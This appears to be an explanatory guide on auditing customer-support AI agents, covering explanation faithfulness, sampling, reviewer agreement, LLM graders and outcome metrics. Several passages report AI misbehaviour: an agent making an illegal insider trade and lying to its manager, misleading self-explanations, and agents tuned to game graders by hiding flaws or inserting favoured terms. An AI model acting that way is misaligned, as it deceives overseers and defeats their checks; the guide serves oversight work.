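Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested how much such explanations are worth. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted how it would answer a slightly different question, with and without reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

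(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations therefore contained real information, and more of it than explanations written by other models. But between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 faced a choice between two groups of pedestrians and said it let the car continue because it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the groups' genders, it intervened.

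Each question had two possible answers and was simpler than a refund conversation. The study also used models to make the predictions, so it does not show how often an explanation would mislead a person. Still, an error rate in that range is too high to rely on an explanation to determine who made a mistake.

Asking the model again later may not help, because the same model can give different answers, and different explanations, for the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. A company also can't look up how far to trust its model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether a model's written reasoning matches its real reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they use different methods.

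Ren and colleagues rank the agent's own account as the weakest of five kinds of evidence, below internal logs, reruns, inspection of the model's internals and outside records. They cite an experiment in which a trading agent made an illegal insider trade and gave its manager a false reason. In the headphones case, the agent's answer about company policy could lead a reviewer to examine the procedure, even though it was correct, so the reviewer should first check the answer against the retrieved documents.

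### What governance practitioners ask to see

Some of the people who oversee agents value this reasoning text more highly. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and subject experts at large companies and surveyed 370 executives. The practitioners preferred traces with the agent's reasoning and tool calls to plain logs of inputs and outputs, and called them a "gold-mine" for finding faults. They are probably right about the tool calls. The reasoning is useful for debugging, where a wrong lead wastes only an hour, but much less useful for assigning blame.

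The practitioners also wanted information that a conversation record alone cannot provide. Almost all said a company first needs an inventory of its agents, with an owner for each. They wanted a card for every agent showing its tools, its degree of autonomy and proof that it has no more access than it needs, along with a map of the other systems it depends on. In an investigation, they wanted to know which permissions the agent had when it made the decision. The retailer could meet that last request by adding one row to its record.

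In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The 40% figure for human oversight of high-impact decisions counts only "highly critical" ratings, so it is not comparable with the other two. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and they thank the company's own experts for their insights. They describe their method in a single sentence. The findings are best read as a list of requests from people who manage many agents, and few of these managers are likely to read refund conversations every day.

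One interviewee in healthcare described the risk that someone with access to patients' data builds an agent and shares it, which lets colleagues without that access get the data through the agent. Reviewing conversations carries a similar risk, because a full trace can show reviewers details that their job would not otherwise allow them to see.

### Customer privacy and full review

The trace usually holds more personal data than the transcript. An order lookup may return an address and a list of past purchases, even if the customer sees only one sentence about the return window. Companies limit this exposure by masking data, restricting access and deleting old records, but each of these can make a wrong refund harder to explain.

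Masking software replaces names, card numbers and similar details with placeholders. In an early interview, Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*, Bavor said that Sierra masks or encrypts personal data before storing it permanently. Gupta and colleagues report that Nubank logs every tool call, along with its results, delays and errors, and masks sensitive fields in the log.

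Masking too much of a conversation removes evidence. If the software hides all dates and order numbers, reviewers can't count the days between purchase and refund. If it masks too little, it leaves in private details that customers mention in passing, such as an illness that explains a late return. For refunds, a sensible compromise is to keep dates and amounts and replace each customer's name with a code that stays the same across conversations. A reviewer can then see that one person asked three times without learning who it was. The masked record still needs some protection, because the combination of date, item and price might identify a customer to a colleague who knows them.

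Limiting access to full records can preserve details that masking would destroy. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a general log of hashes and redacted summaries that points to fuller records under tighter control. They also suggest logging who exports evidence and when. At the retailer, routine reviewers could work from masked records, and someone investigating a wrong refund could open the original after giving a reason. Storing only hashes would not be enough, because a hash can confirm that a text has not changed, but nobody can read the text from it. Hashing also protects phone numbers poorly, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

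How long to keep records depends on what they contain. Old procedures, articles and approvals contain little or no customer data, so the retailer can keep every version for years. Transcripts and tool results are more sensitive, but the retailer may need them if a complaint like the one about the mortgage arrives months later. Within legal limits, it could delete routine conversations once most disputes would have come up and keep flagged ones until the case closes.

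### How many conversations to read

Reviewers can read only a small share of an agent's conversations. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of conversations and a reviewer reads *n* at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each conversation has probability *p* of containing the fault, all *n* conversations are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

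| Conversations read | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 | Fault rate still plausible if the reviewer finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | Up to 3% |
| 300 | 26% | Up to 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Up to 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Up to 0.1% |

The right-hand column uses the usual 95% standard. If 1% of conversations had a fault, a random sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time. When a sample contains no faults, dividing three by the number of conversations read gives the approximate upper limit on the fault rate. A retailer with 10,000 conversations a day that finds no faults in a random sample of 300 could still be mishandling almost 100 a day.

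Reading 3,000 conversations at four minutes each would take 200 hours. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If a reviewer notices only 70% of them, *p* falls from 0.001 to 0.0007, and the chance of finding the fault in 300 conversations drops from 26% to 19%. For rare faults, choosing the conversations more carefully is better than reading more of them.

### Choosing which conversations to read

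Suppose refunds make up 5% of the retailer's conversations and the fault occurs only in refunds. A fault in one of every 1,000 conversations is then a fault in one of every 50 refund conversations. Reviewers would have a 95% chance of finding it by reading 150 refund conversations, but would need to read 3,000 for the same chance if they chose from all conversations.

Bavor described tools that steer reviewers towards likely problems in this way. A sample of angry or abandoned conversations would have missed the headphones refund, because the customer was satisfied, so Bavor's claim that there was no value in looking at a hundred great conversations goes too far. A random sample is also the simplest way to estimate how often the agent goes wrong. If the retailer reviews a larger share of refunds than of other conversations, it has to correct for this when it calculates the overall fault rate.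 If refunds make up 5% of conversations, a 2% fault rate among refunds and none elsewhere gives an overall rate of 0.1% (0.05 × 2%).

Meituan's system divides its review capacity between the most suspicious cases, some borderline ones, and some that look harmless or unusual. The borderline cases show where the first screening is unreliable, and the harmless or unusual ones can reveal new kinds of fault. *CARE* warns that reviewing only the most suspicious cases would reinforce the screener's existing biases. Low satisfaction or repeated requests for a human can raise suspicion, but the team does not treat them as proof of a fault.

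Search works better once a reviewer knows what to look for. The retailer can search its database for every refund paid more than 14 days after a purchase made on or after 1 June. This takes seconds and covers every conversation, provided the purchase dates come from the order system. A second search can list every conversation since 1 June in which the agent retrieved "Returns by post", including those where it promised a refund but did not pay one. Some of these customers will have received the right answer anyway, so someone still has to check the list.

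Software can also group similar conversations, so a reviewer can read a few from each group and watch for groups that are new or growing. Bavor said Sierra's tools spotted a shipping depot outage eight to ten hours before the client would have. The support team in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* counts the conversations affected by each group of problems, which helps it decide what to fix first. Analysing one report takes about a working day. Grouping by topic is less useful for a fault like the wrong refund, because the faulty conversation reads like the correct ones. Grouping refunds by the documents the agent retrieved would be more likely to isolate the fault.

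### When reviewers disagree

A sample of conversations is not very useful if the result depends on who reviews it. Reviewers at the retailer may disagree because a conversation is unclear or because they know different rules. Bavor said that a client with an official 30-day return policy might in practice allow 45 days for returning customers. A reviewer who knows about that exception will approve a refund that a newcomer marks as an error.

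The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree, but it can be flattering. When faults are rare, two people who flag conversations at random will agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

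Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 conversations, each flags ten, and they agree on 90. By chance, they would both flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so *p*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. Kappa is this low because both reviewers flagged only five of the 15 conversations that either of them found faulty. Each flagged another five that the other passed.

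Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as a sign that people understand the labels and apply them consistently. Even experts can fall short of that. In Chen and colleagues' study, they scored 0.72 on a related measure when naming the component that caused a failure and 0.64 when naming the step. They then settled the uncertain cases through discussion. The retailer should do the same and write down any rule that settles a dispute, since the agent may need it too.

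Kappa also depends on how common faults are in the sample. If both reviewers had flagged half of the conversations and still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.8. A company that switches from reviewing random conversations to reviewing suspicious ones could see kappa rise even if its reviewers haven't improved. Reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, for example if they misread the refund policy in the same way.

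### Tired reviewers and too much trust

If one in every 1,000 conversations has a fault, a reviewer reading random samples will see about 999 good conversations for each bad one. Sterz and colleagues warn that such trouble-free runs make people careless. *LEDGER* (2026) notes that reconstructing an agent's work more carefully can improve the audit, but that this takes more effort as sessions get longer and more complex. It proposes software that links the agent's claims to the evidence for them.

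Little direct evidence exists on fatigue among people who review conversations. The teaching consultants in Szymanski and colleagues' study tired quickly, but they were writing advice, not looking for faults. None of the studies cited here measured how many more errors a reviewer misses at the end of a shift.

The evidence on over-trust is also indirect, because it shows that AI diagnoses are often wrong but not how often reviewers accept the wrong ones. Even when Chen and colleagues let an AI investigator rerun the failed system, it found the decisive step only a third of the time. Zhu and Pu gave five models some records that fitted two causes equally well. They told the models to name a cause only if the evidence supported it, but two of the five still named a cause every time. A reviewer who sees a confident diagnosis next to each conversation has little reason to suspect that it was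 a guess.

The retailer can measure both problems by planting known faults in the review queue. Ren and colleagues propose a similar test for trading agents, to see whether reviewers find a planted fault and every decision it affected. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted faulty refunds, the retailer can use the 70% detection rate directly in the sampling formula. Comparing detection rates in the first and last hours of a shift would show whether fatigue matters.

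To limit over-trust in the software, reviewers can record their own verdict before they see its verdict. Meituan's system takes a similar precaution with the AI models that inspect its conversations, hiding which version of the agent was involved and what earlier checks concluded. It also has a second reviewer challenge the first. Staff who approve refunds before the agent pays them can also trust it too much. Ren and colleagues suggest tracking how long approvals take and how often people overrule the agent. If a manager approves every large refund within three seconds, the record correctly shows that each one was approved, but nobody has really checked them.

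## Automated grading of conversations

Reviewers at the retailer can read a few hundred conversations a week. An automated grader, a language model that scores conversations against written criteria, can read all of them. But it makes mistakes, and sometimes flags twice as many conversations as are faulty.

### How a grader works

The grading model's prompt contains the transcript or trace of one conversation and a criterion, such as whether the agent stated the right refund window. The model returns a verdict, usually pass or fail, with a short reason. Software then adds up the verdicts and lists the failed conversations for staff to open.

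Some checks don't need a language model. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that work alongside people, uses model grading only where code cannot determine the result from the system's state. The retailer's database search already finds every refund paid outside the refund window. A model grader is more useful for judging what the agent said, such as whether it explained a refusal clearly.

The grading instructions in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) combine the two methods. The grader reads the agent's instructions, the conversation and, when available, a rule-based checker's evidence of which tools the agent used. It must judge the agent only on information the agent could see. Its possible verdicts include that the agent correctly handed the conversation to a person or correctly said a request was out of scope, so the agent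 does not fail just because a customer left without a refund.

For the retailer, the instructions for one criterion might look like this:

The "correct refund window" criterion applies only if the customer asked to return a working item. Otherwise, the grader answers "does not apply". The grader takes the purchase date from the order lookup, whatever date the customer gives. The window is 14 days for purchases on or after 1 June and 30 days for earlier ones. The conversation fails if the agent stated a different window, or if it offered or refused a refund against that rule. Otherwise, it passes. The grader writes the reason first, quoting the agent's words, and then the verdict.

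Step 2 works only if the grader can read the trace. Step 5 follows a finding in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on systems that review contracts and software. Wahi argues that a model that gives its score first will then write reasons to fit it. Asking a code grader for its reasons before its score raised its exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. That was only five more matches among 54 code directories, so the gain is uncertain, but the change takes almost no effort.

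### How staff calibrate it

Calibration means adjusting the grader until its labels match human labels often enough. Operations staff label a set of conversations and write down the reason for each label. They settle their disagreements and turn the reasons into criteria. Someone then adjusts the grading prompt using part of the labelled set and tests it on the rest.

Without a separate test set, a grader can look much more accurate than it is. Wahi tuned the code grader's prompt on 15 directories until it matched 80% of the scores, but the same prompt matched only 51.9% across all 54 directories.

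Bad labels also do harm. In Wahi's contract-review system, software that converted reviewers' feedback into labels marked some faulty contracts as sound. An automatic tuning process then deleted correct tax rules from the agent's prompt because following them led to answers that disagreed with those labels.

### The Nubank study

Gupta and colleagues calibrated graders for Nubank's card-delivery agent. Three operations analysts who knew the business rules labelled each conversation and explained their decisions, and the team treated the majority label as correct. They used 40% of the conversations for tuning, 30% for choosing between versions of the prompt and 30% for the final test.

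A method called GEPA tuned the grading instructions over about 500 rounds. In each round, GPT-4.1-mini graded a few conversations, and a stronger model, GPT-5.1, rewrote the instructions using the grading mistakes and the analysts' reasons. The table gives each grader's accuracy on the test conversations.

| Criterion | Labelled conversations | Always guessing the commoner label | Hand-written prompt | Tuned prompt |
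|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card reissue failure | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Address collection | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Delivery data check | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The hand-written prompt for grading address collection did worse than a grader that gave every conversation the same label. This criterion asks whether the agent collected a full delivery address, plus an extra detail such as an apartment number or landmark, before sending a replacement card. The original prompt, about 12 lines long, failed the agent in conversations where nobody needed a replacement card or the customer had already confirmed the address on file. It also didn't define what counted as an extra detail. The tuned prompt has about 80 lines and deals with each of these cases in a four-step decision. Much of what it added came from the analysts' written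 reasons, so a company that collects only pass and fail labels would lose a large part of the benefit.

The improvement to 88.9% is less certain than it looks because the test set had only 27 conversations (30% of 90). The tuned grader got 24 right, and always guessing the same verdict would have got 21. The 95% interval for the grader's accuracy is about 72% to 96%, which includes the 78% that guessing would have scored. The paper's margin of error is zero, but it measures only the variation between repeated runs on the same conversations. The results for card reissue and delivery data are more reliable because each used more than 240 test conversations. The tuned grader still got more than a quarter of verdicts wrong on delivery data.

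Gupta and colleagues also checked whether seven models gave the same verdicts on card reissue failure. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 with the hand-written prompt to 0.745 with the tuned one. GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95. The team concludes that clear criteria give stable scores across vendors, but all seven models are OpenAI's. The kappa of 0 is also puzzling. The team attributes it to GPT-4.1-mini giving every test conversation the same label, but reports 77.8% accuracy for the same model and prompt on this criterion, where a single label would score about 51%.

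### Grader scores and customers' ratings

Nubank then tested five agents on live customers. It measured satisfaction with the transactional net promoter score, which is based on asking customers right after a support conversation how likely they are to recommend the company. The self-service rate is the share of requests closed without a human employee. All figures are in percentage points.

| Agent | Change in satisfaction | Change in self-service rate | Satisfaction compared with expert staff |
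|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explainer | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

These large gains can't be credited to the graders alone. The first card-delivery agent could only search help articles and transfer customers to staff. Later versions could look up deliveries and reissue cards, which would have pleased customers no matter how Nubank graded the conversations.

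Gupta and colleagues also report a strong correlation between grader scores and customer satisfaction across versions of the card-delivery agent, but they give no coefficient. In the two best versions, the average failure rate fell by 20 to 25 points and satisfaction rose by as much as 37 points. Another version barely improved on either the graders' criteria or customer satisfaction.

This is good evidence that Nubank's graders could recognise a much better agent, but weaker evidence that they could choose between two similar versions, because adding tools would raise both measures together. Nubank also used the graders to discard unpromising versions before launch, so nobody knows whether customers would have rated those versions as poorly as the graders did.

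The relationship between failures and satisfaction also seems to vary between agents. For debt management, failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For credit limits, failures on two criteria fell by about 15 and 11 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5. Another company would therefore have to check its graders against its own customers' satisfaction, probably separately for refunds and deliveries.

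### From flagged conversations to a fault rate

Suppose the retailer's grader checks 50,000 conversations and flags 8% of them as faulty. To estimate how many are actually faulty, the retailer needs to know the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of faulty conversations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of fault-free conversations it passes. If sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.95, the grader misses one in five faulty conversations and wrongly flags one in 20 fault-free ones.

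The flagged conversations are a mixture of real faults and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula first used for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the retailer, that is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75, or 4%.

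| | Faulty | Fault-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Passed | 400 | 45,600 | 46,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 48,000 | 50,000 |

So 2,400 of the 4,000 flags are false, and the grader misses 400 faults. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 24 times as many fault-free conversations as faulty ones.

Nubank's results give only a single accuracy figure, which isn't enough for this calculation. Such a figure can also mislead when faults are far more common in the test set than in live traffic. The labels for card reissue failure were split almost evenly between faulty and fault-free conversations. If the grader for this failure were right 82% of the time on both kinds, and 4% of live conversations were faulty, about five out of six of its flags would be false.

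### The uncertainty from a small labelled set

The correction treats sensitivity and specificity as known, but the retailer has to estimate them from labels. Suppose staff label 100 fault-free conversations and the grader wrongly flags five. The estimate of specificity is 0.95, but the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98. Small differences in that range change the answer a great deal:

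| Real specificity | True fault rate if the grader flags 8% |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.94 | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 4.0% |
| 0.96 | 5.3% |
| 0.98 | 7.7% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a 95% interval that includes this uncertainty. With labels for 100 faulty and 100 fault-free conversations, the retailer's interval runs from 0% to about 9%, which is nearly useless. With 1,000 fault-free labels, it narrows to between 2% and 6%. Grading more than the current 50,000 conversations would hardly help. The paper also has a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two groups, which here gives about six fault-free conversations for each faulty one.

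The retailer could instead skip the grader and have staff label a random sample. With 1,100 labels, the estimate for a 4% fault rate would range from about 3% to 5%, which is narrower than the corrected grader's range for the same number of labels. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven grader models they tested on a public set of chatbot comparisons was accurate enough to beat human labelling alone, although a small model was accurate enough on an easier set.

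The grader is still useful for choosing which conversations to read, because two in five of those it flags are faulty, compared with one in 25 overall. The retailer can also reuse the same labels every week, because the correction remains valid when the fault rate changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Comparing two versions of the agent

That condition may fail when the agent changes. Suppose a new version makes mistakes in 4% of conversations, as the old one did, but writes clearer refusals. The grader now wrongly flags 3% of good conversations instead of 5%, so the share of all conversations it flags drops from 8% to 6.1%. If the retailer corrects the 6.1% using the old specificity, it gets a fault rate of 1.4% and wrongly reports that the agent has improved.

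*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which one automated grader ranked two language models in the wrong order. The better model was ahead by 4.8 percentage points on biology questions, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The grader was much worse at judging one model's answers than the other's, so a correction that used the same error rates for both increased the error. It put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

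Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction formula, for each version. It is 0.75 in the retailer's example. When it is close to zero, the correction magnifies small errors, and when it differs between versions, the versions can't share one set of error rates. Staff should therefore label some conversations from each version before comparing them. If the figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the formula that gives the best result.

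A report that met these standards could be short:

> The grader flagged 8% of 50,000 conversations in June. After correction for grader error, the estimated share of faulty conversations was 4% (95% interval 2% to 6%, including uncertainty from the labelled set). In the labelled set, which came entirely from agent version 47, the grader flagged 80% of 100 faulty conversations and 5% of 1,000 fault-free ones.

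### Known biases

All of this is still necessary with newer models. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested 22 recent models on real calls from their employer, the communications company Dialpad. The best model was right 88.1% of the time on yes-or-no questions about service quality.

Some of the models return a probability with each answer. On questions about quality and procedure, three of these were right 91% to 96% of the time when they gave a probability of at least 90%, so a company could accept those verdicts and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. Most of the models were poor at recognising that no answer fitted. In a separate task, eight of nine correctly identified at most 27% of the customer requests that matched nothing on the list. The retailer should therefore test the "does not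 apply" option in its refund criterion before relying on it.

A company may also show a grader two replies and ask which is better, but the order of the replies can decide the result. Laskar and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and one OpenAI model chose whichever reply came first in 45.6% of pairs. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 7.2%. A company can correct for this by running every comparison in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie.

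Length affects graders too. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of a reply's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A conciseness grader may therefore measure little more than word count. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), length bias also varies between model families, so a fix that works for one provider's model may not work for another's.

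Details unrelated to quality can also change a verdict. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) altered details such as the employee's name, level of politeness or job title in 3,000 real transcripts of human support staff. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of pass-or-fail verdicts changed. Showing the model the employee's past scores had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of verdicts. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little. It is safer to withhold such details, as Meituan does with the agent's version and earlier verdicts.

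Graders are also better at some criteria than others. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human reviewers on 242 retail and telecom conversations. Both models gave scores close to the humans' for how efficiently the agent used its turns. But the human scores were at most two-thirds of the models' for whether the customer's goal was met after a speech-recognition error. The models' safety scores also differed widely from the humans', especially in telecom. The study compares average scores from a small sample, and the human reviewers disagreed a lot with each other about goals.

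Automated graders can be more accurate than human annotators. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o grader with ordinary human annotators on summaries of 522 support cases. The grader came closer to an expert auditor's labels on almost every measure and worked about 15 times as fast. The criteria were three simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the summary covered the customer's problem. For questions like these, a company gains more from having an expert work on the labels than from using a large team of annotators.

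### When the grader shares the agent's blind spots

If the agent and the grader run on the same model, the grader may accept the agent's mistakes as correct. Models also tend to favour their own output over other models', a bias that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference.

Using another company's model helps less than one might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made very similar errors, even when from different providers. The paper also cites evidence that a panel of smaller models from several vendors can reduce bias. But a panel cannot remove a bias that all its members share, and their agreement would make the wrong verdict look more convincing.

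A grader can miss errors because the company's own documents are outdated or wrong. In the headphones case, an old article about postal returns gave a 30-day window. If the retailer lets the grader look up the refund policy in the same help articles, the grader may find that article too and approve the refund. The criterion above avoids this by stating the refund window. But if the specialist who misread the policy wrote both the procedure and the criterion, the grader will repeat the mistake. Someone else in operations should write or check the criterion, and reviewers should keep reading a random sample that includes conversations the grader passed.

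### Agents tuned to please the grader

Once a team changes the agent to raise its score, the score becomes less trustworthy. Wahi describes an automatic process that rewrote a contract-review agent's instructions. The grader checked whether the agent's explanations matched the experts' and gave a lot of weight to certain terms. The process added those terms to every explanation, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects.

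Biddulph and Carroll (2026) deliberately produced the same effect in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They used GEPA, the method Nubank used on its graders, to tune the model doing the task against scoring rules with intentional loopholes. In one task, the model had to build a chain of words and then criticise its own answer. The grader marked the answer down because of this criticism, so the tuned model stopped admitting flaws. Measured scores generally rose while real quality fell. A refund agent could similarly stop admitting uncertainty if its grader penalised every "I'm not certain, let me check".

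The tuned prompts usually described the trick in plain language. When Biddulph and Carroll had another model delete those lines, exploitation fell and real quality improved. This is encouraging for companies that control their agents through text, because an operations specialist can read a proposed change and ask why it would help a customer. But the experiment made detection easier than it might be in practice. The tuning model was told to look for loopholes in most runs, and the deleting model was told which trick to remove.

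Nubank tuned its graders to match people's labels, which is safer than tuning an agent to match a grader. But its staff also investigated failures that the graders found and corrected the agent's prompt by hand. Over ten versions, such corrections can also fit the agent to the grader, though more slowly. Nubank could check for this because it also measured customer satisfaction. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, says that no improvement should be trusted without such independent evidence, and distinguishes tuning against a fixed grader from changing the agent and the grader together. If the retailer revises its grader in June, it should regrade May's conversations with the new one before comparing the two months.

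### Which tasks belong to operations

Building a good grader mostly requires knowing what a good conversation looks like, and operations staff know that best. The arithmetic takes less work, but mistakes in it are harder to see.

| Task | Who should do it | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing criteria and defining pass and fail | Operations | Leaving out cases where the criterion does not apply |
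| Labelling conversations and giving reasons | Operations, including someone who did not write the procedure | Recording only the verdict |
| Updating labels after a policy change | Operations | Keeping labels that follow the old rule |
| Choosing which conversations to label and which to hold back for testing | Analyst with statistical training | Labelling only flagged conversations |
| Estimating fault rates and comparing versions | Analyst with statistical training | Using one version's error rates for another |
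| Supplying traces and processing verdicts | Engineer | Replacing a missing verdict with a default score |

Reviewers who label only flagged conversations find faults quickly and learn how many flags are false. But they can't measure the grader's sensitivity, because the faults it missed are all in the conversations it passed.

The engineer's mistake in the last row happened to Wahi. A tuning process replaced the code grader's entire list of criteria with a placeholder. The grader stopped returning usable scores, and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 each time without flagging the failure. Because most of the correct scores were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the process chose the placeholder prompt as its best version.

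A company without an analyst can still use a grader to choose which conversations staff should read. To estimate the fault rate, it can have staff label a random sample of conversations each month and report the percentage with faults, which needs no correction for grader error.

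## Measuring customer outcomes over time

Suppose a customer returns a pair of headphones within the refund window. The agent looks up the order, runs the refund tool and tells the customer to expect $80 within five days. An automated grader passes the conversation on every criterion, and the customer gives it five stars. But the customer's card has expired, and the bank sends the money back to the retailer. Ten days after the chat, the customer phones the support line, and an employee opens a new case. A reviewer who read only the first conversation and its trace would think the agent had solved the problem.

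### Records outside the transcript

The phone call is a repeat contact, a second request from the same customer about the same problem. To count repeat contacts, the retailer must link its chat, phone and email records by customer and decide how many days after the first contact a second one still counts. A seven-day limit would miss this call, so 14 days is safer for refunds.

Reversed decisions are another sign of failure. If an employee pays a refund that the agent refused, the agent was probably wrong, although some employees give in to persistent customers. A customer may also ask their bank to reverse a card payment, which costs the retailer a fee as well as the sale.

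Complaints and cancellations show more serious harm, but they are harder to interpret. Few unhappy customers complain, and complaints can fall simply because the form is harder to find. Customers also cancel for many reasons, often months after a bad conversation. The retailer can compare how often customers cancel after a failed request with how often similar customers cancel after a successful one.

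Averages can hide a group that the agent serves badly. Suppose nine in ten customers write in fluent English, and 4% of them come back, compared with 14% of the other customers. The overall rate is 5%. If the second group's rate jumps to 24%, the overall rate rises only to 6%. The dialect gap that Seshadri and colleagues found in simulations is a good reason to check results by group.

These records mostly reveal failures that hurt the customer, so they would miss the undeserved refund of 23 June.

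### Four measures and how to inflate them

Companies usually summarise results in a few percentages, and a team can improve each of them without improving the agent.

| Measure | Definition | How to raise it without helping anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Self-service rate | Share of requests closed without a human employee | Hide the option to reach a person |
| Resolution rate | Share of requests that count as solved under a stated rule | Count silence as success, or leave difficult requests out of the total |
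| Satisfaction | Average rating, or share of good ratings, in a survey after the conversation | Send the survey before the customer knows whether the refund arrived |
| Transactional net promoter score | Share of customers who answer 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend the company, minus the share who answer 0 to 6 | Pass frustrated customers to staff and survey only those who stay with the agent |

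Gupta and colleagues warn about the last of these. At Nubank they measure the score separately for the agent and for human experts, because a company can usually raise satisfaction by letting the agent resolve fewer cases on its own. Suppose 100 customers use an agent, of whom 50 answer 9 or 10 and 30 answer 6 or below. The score is +20. If the agent hands 20 of the 30 unhappy customers to staff before the survey, 80 customers remain and the score rises to +50 ((50 − 10) ÷ 80). The agent has not improved, although those 20 customers may well be better off with a person.

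A company should therefore consider satisfaction and self-service rates together. Nubank's satisfaction gains are more convincing for the agents whose self-service rate also rose.

### Closing more requests and solving fewer

The self-service rate can rise while fewer customers get what they need. Suppose the retailer compares two versions of its agent on the same 1,000 requests.

| | Old version | New version |
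|---|---|---|
| Closed by the agent | 600 | 700 |
| Share of those customers who return | 5% | 20% |
| Customers who return | 30 | 140 |
| Solved by the agent | 570 | 560 |
| Left for staff in the end | 430 | 440 |

The self-service rate rises by ten points, but the agent solves ten fewer requests and staff handle ten more. The new version solves more requests than the old one only if fewer than 18.6% of its customers return (130 ÷ 700).

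The new version is also worse at requests that the old one could handle. Suppose it closes the same 600 requests and another 100. Even if all 100 of the extra customers came back, 40 of the original 600 must have come back too, compared with 30 with the old version.

This calculation treats every customer who does not return as satisfied, but some of them will have given up. The retailer can check by phoning a random sample of these customers. If one in ten still has the problem, the old version solved about 513 requests, not 570.

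### Telling a decline from a bad day

The share of customers who return will vary from day to day even if nothing has changed. A control chart, which factories have used for about a century, shows how much variation to expect. The retailer plots the share for each day and draws limits above and below the long-run average *p*:

*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of conversations in each period. With 500 refund conversations a day and an average return rate of 5%, the daily limits are 2.1% and 7.9%, so a single day at 7% is within the normal range. A week has 3,500 conversations and limits of 3.9% and 6.1%, so a whole week at 7% is worth investigating.

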